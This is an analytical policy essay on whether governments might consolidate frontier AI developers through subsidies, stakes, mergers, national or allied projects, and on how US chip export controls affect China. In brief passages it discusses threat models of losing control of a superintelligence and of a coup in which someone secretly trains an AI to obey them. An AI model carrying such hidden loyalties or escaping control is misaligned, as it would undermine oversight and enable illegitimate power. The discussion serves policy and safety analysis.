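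But rivalry does not always favour big companies. As the Second World War approached, Thurman Arnold, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, argued that dominant companies were holding back production to protect their future control of the market. Franklin Roosevelt revived a case against the aluminium monopoly Alcoa because the company was expanding too slowly. Once the United States entered the war, the government postponed that case and many others, and worked with Alcoa to build new plants. After the war, the government sold many of those plants to two new competitors, which ended the monopoly.

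American defence companies also merged most heavily after the Cold War, when the threat had receded and military budgets were falling. AI developers could likewise merge if investment fell sharply and only a few could still pay for frontier training runs. A government that wanted to keep its industry dispersed would then have to worry about bankruptcies at home as well as the size of a rival's data centres.

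## How could a government re-concentrate the industry, and would it gain speed?

A government could reduce the number of AI developers without ordering a merger. It could give one company cheaper chips, buy only from that company or take shares in it, and wait for the others to fall behind. It could also approve mergers it would once have blocked, or use emergency powers to decide who receives new chips. The strongest tool is a single national project that holds most of the country's frontier compute. So far governments have mostly used the weaker tools, partly because the stronger ones need more money and political agreement.

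### Subsidies and cheap compute

A subsidy concentrates an industry only if some developers get it and others don't. By the governments' own announcements, these are among the largest programmes in four places:

| Place | Programme | Size | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CHIPS Act manufacturing grants (2022) | $39 billion | Chipmakers such as Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron |
| China | Third state chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
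| European Union | Fund for AI "gigafactories" (2025) | €20 billion | Groups that build very large data centres |
| South Korea | National Growth Fund (2025) | 150 trillion won over five years (about $100 billion) | AI, chips and several other industries |

The sums are hard to compare because they cover different things and often depend on private money. None of the four mainly funds frontier developers. The American and Chinese programmes increase the supply of chips, which helps every developer that can buy them. Some Chinese cities also give start-ups vouchers towards their computing bills, and the EU wants researchers and small companies to use its gigafactories. Both measures help small developers survive.

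South Korea comes closest to choosing national champions. In August 2025 its government picked five teams, among them LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, to build national AI models with public chips and data. It planned to drop teams in stages until two remained. The government wanted to depend less on American and Chinese models, so this is a small case of a state narrowing its own field because of foreign competition. But none of the five was a frontier developer, and a team that loses its public chips can continue with private money.

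American subsidies of $39 billion are small compared with what developers already spend. Anthropic's agreement to rent data centres from xAI costs up to $15 billion a year, and at that rate the subsidies would cover it for less than three years. To make one American developer a champion through subsidies alone, Washington would probably have to pay it tens of billions of dollars every year.

### What subsidies do to safety

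Cheap compute can also change how careful developers are. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race between developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety gets:

performance p = B × X_p^β

safety s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and β and α measure how much extra compute helps. The parameter θ measures the "safety tax". When θ is high, a more powerful system is much harder to make safe.

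A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Its s is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so an s of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and every developer loses d if there is one.

If a government makes compute cheaper for everybody, and each developer buys c times as much and divides it as before, safety (s) changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). It therefore falls if θ is greater than α/β. Take α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5. Doubling compute multiplies s by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, which lowers a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster from 9:1 to about 7.6:1. With two developers that could each cause a disaster, the chance that neither does drops from 81% to 78%. If θ were 0.5, the same subsidy would raise that chance from 81% to about 84%.

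Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. This is weak evidence of a low safety tax, because making a chatbot harmless is much easier than controlling a very capable system.

Unless the safety tax is low, a modest subsidy for a single developer makes a disaster more likely, because the developer's performance grows faster than its safety work. A very large subsidy makes a disaster less likely, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. The chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% as the price that developer pays approaches zero.

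The best recipient also depends on the safety tax. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the government can halve the price of compute for either or both:

- At a moderately high safety tax, it is best to subsidise only the stronger developer.
- At a very high one, that still beats the other subsidies, but it is safer to give none.
- At a low one, if either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is better than helping the stronger. A wide gap would tempt the laggard to cut corners.

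In the model, subsidising the more careful developer reliably improves safety only when that developer is far more careful than its competitors and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the difference in care is small, the subsidy often does harm.

These results give some support to the case for a single, very well-funded project. But a government that gave its favourite only a moderate advantage could end up with a more dangerous race than if it had done nothing.

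But the favourite can relax only when nobody else, including foreign projects, can compete. The US government can't set the price a Chinese project pays for compute, except by restricting its access to chips. If each government gave its own champion nearly free compute, the two champions would again race as equals, and cheaper compute would reduce safety whenever the safety tax was high.

Jensen and colleagues also point out that the result for very large subsidies fails if a developer wants more performance for its own sake, as an army might. They checked their claims by computer at many chosen values but did not prove them. Any safe victory is a success in their model, so, like *Racing to the Precipice*, it leaves out the power a single winner would gain.

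### Contracts, shares and mergers

A government can favour one supplier through its purchases, without paying a subsidy. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Each maximum is about 2% of the $9 billion OpenAI expected to spend on research and development compute that year, so a developer that lost such a contract would stay at the frontier. A contract worth tens of billions of dollars would matter much more, particularly if only one company had a model certified for classified work.

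Equity stakes attracted most of the public debate in 2026. Dolan recounts in *Automatic for the people?* that the US government had already taken 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and later took stakes in several rare-earth companies and in quantum computing companies including IBM. The Intel stake rose in value from $10 billion to $50 billion, and President Trump told Fortune that he should have asked for more.

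Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50% of the big AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. Trump, asked about government stakes in AI companies, said that he and Sanders were not far apart on economics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a milder plan in which leading AI companies would each hand over 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Both plans are still proposals, and Altman's leaves out the board seats included in Sanders's, as Chivers (2026) notes in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*.

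A 5% government stake without voting rights would hardly change the number of independent developers. If the government instead held 50% of each big American developer, with board seats, they would all have the same dominant owner, and a president could tell them to share a training run.

Stakes of either size would also give the government a reason to oppose dispersal later. A per-developer cap lowers the value of the largest companies, and the public fund would bear part of the loss.

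Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun, if the word covers stakes, subsidies, procurement and the allocation of compute. In India, for example, the government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. This definition is broad enough to also cover policies that help new companies enter the market. But Kalash identifies a real conflict of interest when a state is shareholder, customer and regulator at once. Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights and keep antitrust law fully in force.

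Some calls for public ownership have little to do with China. Ackerman (2026) worries in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs control a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. People who favour dispersal share that fear of private power. If voters came to see state ownership as the remedy, the industry could re-concentrate even without a foreign rival.

Merger policy is a stronger tool because it can reduce the number of developers directly. American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) choose which ones to challenge. Under their 2023 guidelines, the agencies measure market concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. They presume a merger is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 points, to above 1,800.

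If the market consisted of the five American frontier developers, with shares measured by the compute they used in December 2025, the index would already be about 2,200. Merging the two smallest, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, would add about 330 points, so every possible merger among the five would look harmful under the guidelines. The agencies would normally measure shares by sales, which could give a different result.

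But guidelines don't bind the agencies, and a government that wanted a merger could decline to challenge it. It might not even have to change its policy, because American courts can allow an otherwise illegal merger if one of the companies is about to fail and has no other buyer. After a crash in AI investment, two of the five could combine on that ground.

### Emergency powers and the case for a national project

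The main emergency law available to an American president is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the Act mostly works by making companies fill government orders before any others. It is poorly suited to seizing an AI developer, but it could change who gets chips.

A government can re-concentrate the industry quickly by controlling who gets new chips. If the total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold each year, the latest year's sales make up 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold, and the latest two years' sales make up 84%. A project that received every new chip for a year would therefore have more compute than everyone else combined, even if its competitors kept all their existing chips. If it received half of the new chips, it would have 30% of the total,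 about the share that OpenAI now has among the five American developers.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He believes that superintelligence will bring a decisive military advantage, and that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). He also argues that a start-up could not protect such a technology from foreign spies, and that the largest data centre might eventually cost a trillion dollars and use a fifth of America's electricity. For these reasons, he expects the government to take charge, probably by working with the companies much as the Pentagon works with its large contractors.

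In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission asked for multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the top priority rating under the emergency production rules. Congress could do all of that without concentrating the industry, because the country could still have five developers, each with more public money and earlier access to chips.

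The cost argument for state involvement has weakened since 2024 because private investors have kept paying for frontier training. Several companies can raise the money for now, but a state may still be needed if costs grow several times larger.

Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely in the United States. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, taking them without fair payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition, and the government has had little practice running large enterprises in recent decades.

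### An allied project that absorbs private ones

Belfield proposes a different kind of large project, a partnership between the American government, allied democracies and the leading companies. The main model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and several allies that share its costs. The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The members agree on funding, partners and a site, and promise in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips.
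2. They build a cluster, train one frontier model as a pilot, and share access to it.
3. If the pilot works, they buy newer chips and train a larger model. They decide every one to two years whether to continue.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Private and national developers join it, or else train smaller models and adapt the ones it shares.
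5. The partnership reassures rivals such as China by letting them monitor some of what it does.

The fourth phase would re-concentrate the industry by depriving private companies of the newest chips. No law would ban these companies from the frontier, but they would fall behind without those chips, perhaps within a year if the partnership took all the best new ones. Licensed companies would get older chips once the partnership had finished training on them, so many companies could still sell AI services even though only one organisation could make the next model.

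Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding hostility between states, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. A national project comes first only on security, and last on hostility, peace and misuse. Private projects are the most feasible, since they already exist, and the allied project is the least feasible. The rankings are Belfield's own judgement, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

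The strongest reason to include allies is that they control parts of the supply chain that America lacks. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines for making them. Allies could slow an American project by withholding these chips or machines, though Belfield doubts that countries relying on American defence would. Several governments would also find it hard to agree secretly on a surprise attack, so China might fear a joint project less than a purely American one.

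The partnership would be slow to gain speed. Companies would already have bought the current chips, so it would start by ordering chips that did not exist yet. If each of the first three phases took one to two years, private developers would stay independent for three to six years. The F-35 programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns, as Belfield admits.

Governing the partnership would also be awkward. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could leave. But an ally that had already paid for its share would have little leverage once the model was finished. Belfield acknowledges that going from about four Western projects to one would concentrate power and require strong oversight from Congress and the courts.

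### One Western project or several?

The most systematic comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. It examines racing, the concentration of power and model security, and Forethought describes it as a rough research note.

A single project would reduce racing between Western companies. The benefit may be modest, since regulators could restrain racing even among several companies, and competition sometimes improves safety. Competitors examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

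The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American compute should lengthen the American lead, and a country with a long lead has more room to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might also centralise, and might do it faster. It could also try to hold America back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And politicians who had merged the industry to beat China would find it hard to explain a pause.

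The formula for splitting compute can be used to estimate roughly how much China could shorten the American lead by responding with a merger of its own. Under that formula, a merger would gain OpenAI about nine months and each of six equal Chinese developers about 13. If both countries merged their developers, the American lead would therefore be four months shorter than if neither did. America would gain less because its industry is already more concentrated than the hypothetical Chinese one. The American lead would grow only if China were slow to copy the merger or unable to copy it.

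Reorganisation would cancel part of the gain. The chips would still sit in separate data centres, and Google's run different software from Nvidia's. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and less innovation from a single project. Security rules would also drive away some researchers and delay the work of the rest. Belfield says protection against hostile states requires intrusive background checks, travel restrictions, and offices with no windows and no personal phones. If all this caused a six-month delay, America would still be three months ahead of where it would have been without a merger, provided China ignored the merger. If China matched it, America would be ten months worse off.

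A single project might be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and harder. Forethought thinks a merger would probably protect models from less capable thieves, but is less sure it would stop China. The government could also require several companies to meet strict security standards and help them do so.

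The comparison is clearer on power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best models to itself without losing customers to a rival. It would also work more closely with the White House, so two centres of power would become almost one. All of this would make a coup easier, including one in which somebody secretly trained the AI to obey them.

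A well-designed project could let private companies adapt and sell its models, and accept outside oversight. But competition forces a company to sell good products, whereas these safeguards would be policies that the project's leaders might later drop. For this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance.

Forethought's paper lists several ways its argument against centralising could be wrong. Regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, or China might lack the chips to respond. The conclusion also depends on how much weight each danger gets. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other estimates. Someone who thinks that danger is much larger, and that one project would be more careful than five, could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to centralise.

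Forethought also rejects the claim that centralisation is inevitable. If the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of training it, the market can support at least two developers. A government worried about national security can contract with developers, as it does with weapons makers.

The government could also limit how far the leading developer gets ahead. One proposal is to make the leader sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier, competitors could always buy a model about ten months behind the leader's best. This wouldn't reduce what the leader could train, so the country would lose little speed, though the leader would have less reason to invest.

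### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman object to a national race on more basic grounds. Even if winning would bring a decisive advantage, the winner would have to survive three dangers in turn.

The first is war. If rivals can spy on the project, they keep up and it gains nothing, but if they can't, they have a reason to attack it before it succeeds. A project could escape this dilemma in three ways. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might stay secret, but that is implausible for a project that uses so much electricity and so many scientists. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to be careful.

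The second risk is losing control of the AI. A new system can beat every army only if it improves too fast for rivals to respond, and that speed would also leave its developers very little time to work out how to control it.

The last danger comes after victory, when the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also use it to overpower the rest of their own country.

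One of their examples shows why a state might race anyway. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one below 10% would make holding back safer than building.

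They also give payoffs for the game as a whole. Two states that hold back get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p, so a state should hold back whenever p is above one ninth. The threshold is this low only because mutual restraint is worth so much. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above one half.

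The danger of a rival attacking first may be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a rival would do so. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not destroy a whole programme, and neither the United States nor China is likely to start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

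The critique also applies only to people who expect total dominance. A government might instead want a national project for a lead of a few months or for better protection against spies. The danger of war would then be lower, but the government would also gain much less in return for giving up dispersal.

It is also unclear how much of the danger comes from merging developers and how much from the race itself. Five private companies rushing towards superintelligence could alarm China as well. But outsiders can believe that private companies are chasing profits, while a state programme with "Manhattan" in its name would leave little doubt about its purpose. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to look quite different from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. At present the most capable models are commercial products, and the same chips serve customers and train the next model.

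Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American national project could provoke the concentrated Chinese effort it was meant to counter. Advocates can reply that waiting for proof would be reckless, because a Chinese project might be well advanced before anyone in Washington knew about it. That risk is a good reason to improve intelligence and plan for a merger, but a weaker reason to carry one out now, since chip orders could re-concentrate the American industry within a year or two.

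### The Super Intelligence Force, and what has changed so far

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Trump had promised a body modelled on the Space Force, a branch of the military, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but the new body is a task force. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, so its report would be due around the beginning of February 2027. It will also recommend ways to strengthen the government's response to breaches and other incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

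The Force coordinates other parts of government and is not meant to be a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not function as a research laboratory either. So it is not a national project.

The Force could prepare the way for a merger. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which is the belief most likely to make a government centralise. The other members include the chairman of the FTC, one of the two agencies that could let AI developers merge, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The published descriptions of the Force don't mention a merger, however, and its report could equally recommend helping several companies at once.

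| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Effect on the number of American frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to chipmakers | In force | None |
| Stakes in Intel, rare-earth and quantum companies | Taken | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | Created, report due in early 2027 | None so far |
| Public stakes in AI developers | Proposed | None at 5%; at 50%, one dominant owner for all |
| Manhattan Project-like programme | Recommended in 2024 | Could leave all five in place |
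| Allied partnership | Proposed by a researcher | Would absorb most or all of them |

None of the government's measures so far has merged two frontier developers or forced one out. SpaceX's purchase of xAI changed xAI's owner but left the number of frontier developers at five. Anthropic's rental of xAI's Colossus 1, a commercial deal that no government ordered, was the clearest recent step towards concentration.

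## Do export controls relieve the pressure or add to it?

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to hold the rival back instead of merging its own developers. The United States has done this since October 2022 by restricting China's access to advanced chips. If the restrictions keep China far enough behind, the United States can safely divide its compute among more developers. But they could also lead China to pool the chips it still has, and the United States would then face the concentrated rival it feared.

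### How chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence, for which destinations and for which users. The rules still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so reselling it abroad can also require a licence. They also cover many chips made in other countries with American designs, software or machinery. A Malaysian company that resells Taiwanese-made Nvidia chips to a Chinese buyer can therefore break American law. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the purpose of the rules is to limit China's AI, and controlling chips is only a means of doing so.

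BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It does half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same.

| Date | Main change | What happened next |
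|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools going to China | BIS tightened the rule a year later |
| October 2023 | Limits based on processing power, and more countries covered | Still the basis of the controls |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide | The government never enforced it |
| April–July 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Washington agreed to allow sales after three months |
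| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | In force |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

The first rule applied to chips that had both high processing speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions in China with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test and restricted chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400.

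The Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have gone much further. It sorted countries into tiers, gave many of them quotas measured in total processing performance (TPP), and controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, complained in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the rule amounted to a worldwide licensing regime for mainstream products. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

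The reversal on the H20 was partly deal-making with Beijing. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* also attributes it to a disagreement about strategy. The Biden administration had wanted as wide a lead over China as possible, so it kept tightening the limit on what China could buy. Under the alternative, a "sliding scale", America sells China chips that are some way behind its best and raises the limit as Chinese chips improve.

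The H200 licences of January 2026 fit the second strategy, since the H200 is far more powerful than the H20. The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders, and every shipment is first tested in the United States. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American users. That limit will stop rising once American customers move on to newer chips.

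However, permission to sell does not guarantee orders. In August 2025, weeks after the US government agreed to allow sales of the H20, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it.

### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them legally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chinese customers had reserved much of this capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

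Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers access by companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Under the rule, a company's nationality depends on its ownership, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese.

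Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). It equals about 330 newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

Even 760 H100s could have completed the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, one of the best Chinese models of early 2026, in a little over seven months. This assumes each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so that together they perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. But developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the threshold would still severely limit a company that had no other chips.

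BIS anticipated some obvious ways round the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of ten linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the rule also covers an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre operator won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies (National Law Review, 2026).

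Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS has not published the criteria it will use, so nobody can yet tell how many licences it will grant.

A second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, except for buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports. BIS considers these five countries unusually likely to be used to reroute chips to China. Their addition brings the number of countries to which such exports need a licence to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

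The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to take orders from Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

The controls surprisingly omit data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The Carnegie Endowment points out that existing law gives BIS little power over these data centres, because selling a chip to a company that operates in the United States is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict access to chips through the cloud.

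### How far could the rule set China back?

Estimates of China's compute have risen since the spring, when ChinaTalk counted 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, now puts the total at 4.6 million, including about 1 million rented abroad. Before the new rule, it forecast that the total would reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

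The institute also estimates that America has about 16 times China's compute for training AI. If China had 4.6 million H100-equivalents, that ratio would give America 74 million, but the whole world had only about 20 million at the end of 2025. So the ratio must come from a narrower count of Chinese chips, and the lower ratios of five to eight are a safer basis for deciding how far America could split its compute.

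ChinaTalk now estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute and a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The second share is higher because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can't legally import those chips, so they would have had to rent or smuggle them. He published the analysis on social media, and it needs independent confirmation.

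ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later Chinese developers will reach a given amount of compute, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay China by between five and six months, and stopping a fifth by about two. The delay in model quality would probably be shorter, since Chinese developers can learn from American ones.

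Enforcement should be easier than usual in one respect, because just three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the foreign compute that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants.

Companies can still rent chips without a licence if they use them only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance needs recommender systems for TikTok but also develops frontier models. To enforce the condition, inspectors would have to know which programs the chips were running, and a chip can switch from recommender systems to frontier model development in moments.

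Smuggling could replace some of what Chinese companies lose. Epoch AI has found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's B300, which is banned from export to China, was recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

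It is also unclear how hard the Commerce Department will try to enforce the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is very unusual (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Commerce had faced criticism for being slow to act against Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before during the same controversy, and ChinaTalk says President Trump then pressed the company's board to bring him back. Rhodium Group expects a middle path between strict enforcement and deals with China (*Recursive Self-Denial*, 2026).

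### Does a longer lead leave more room for dispersal?

Under the break-even rule, a country with five times its rival's compute can have five equal developers that each match the rival's total. Removing a fifth of China's compute would raise the ratio from 5 to 6.25. Removing a third, the share of its most useful chips that it rents, would raise it to 7.5. America would then have room for at most one or two more such developers. If BIS stops only half of the rentals, the ratio rises to about 6 at best.

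A longer lead could also let a country slow down at a dangerous moment. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued that democracies need the largest possible lead so they have "breathing room" to set a safer pace. 80,000 Hours argues that China depends on American chips to keep up, so fear of China is a weaker reason to rush than many people think. The same reasoning supports dispersal, because if America can control how quickly China advances, it has less need to make its own industry move as fast as possible.

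This assumes that politicians would eventually consider the lead long enough. Qian doubts this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. When Qian visited Washington, several people said that tighter controls would make America more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how far ahead would be far enough. Qian thinks many Americans treat China's ambitions and resources as if they were achievements, and worry that benchmarks miss some hidden advantage. A few extra months of lead won't reassure people who believe this.

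In the two-state game, export controls reduce America's loss from falling behind, l. But America's AI industry stays dispersed only if its leaders perceive l to be lower than the value they place on dispersal. A government that places little value on dispersal will re-concentrate the industry even when it is well ahead.

Compute is also a weak guide to capability. According to the Institute for Progress, a 16-fold advantage in compute has given America a lead over China of only about six and a half months. The Institute attributes part of China's success to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Controls may therefore lengthen America's lead less than the chip numbers suggest. But if more chips bring only a small lead, a country also loses little by dispersing them, whether or not the controls work.

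### Could controls concentrate China's industry?

The controls reduce America's fear of falling behind but increase China's, which raises China's l in the game. This matters to America because a merger would change China's position far more than the new rule could.

Suppose China has six equal developers and its training compute grows fivefold a year. Merging them would gain about 13 months. Taking away a third of their compute would set them back ln(1.5) / ln(5) years, or about three months. So if the rule raised the chance of a Chinese merger by more than about 23 percentage points (3 ÷ 13), America would on average end up worse off. With ChinaTalk's estimate of a six-month delay, the threshold is about 46 percentage points.

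These figures are based on an instant merger of six equal developers, so they overstate its benefit. But a merger is more valuable when compute grows more slowly. If controls cut the growth of Chinese training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the gain from merging rises from 13 months to 23, or from 8 months to 11 if training methods also become three times as efficient each year.

There is no public evidence that Beijing is reserving chips for a favoured developer, but it has ways to do so. Companies must register generative AI services with the government before offering them to the Chinese public, and Lawfare describes this requirement as part of a system of incentives that tighter American controls strengthen. Those controls could also increase the state's influence over who gets chips. A start-up that rents chips from a foreign provider in Malaysia might have to use Chinese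 chips instead, and would then depend on a few domestic suppliers that the state can direct.

Large Chinese companies would probably cope with export controls better than start-ups, since they already own chips and could keep them for their own researchers. China's AI industry could therefore become more concentrated through bankruptcies and takeovers even if Beijing did nothing.

Shortages also give China a reason to build its own supply. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT, a chip for training AI, will be available in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But Beijing had already set out to reduce its dependence on foreign technology in its *Made in China 2025* plan of 2015, seven years before the first chip rule.

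The effort has also produced few chips so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In testimony to Congress, Feith cited estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips this year, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei also lacks high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this memory in December 2024. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

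Chinese companies evidently still prefer American chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's rented and foreign capacity. BIS returned the applications without a decision. For the next few years, controls can hold China back despite its spending on domestic chips. The longer-term risk is that China builds a chip supply that Washington can't restrict at all.

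Beijing objected to the November rule at once. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified any countermeasures, and governments often protest this way without reorganising an industry.

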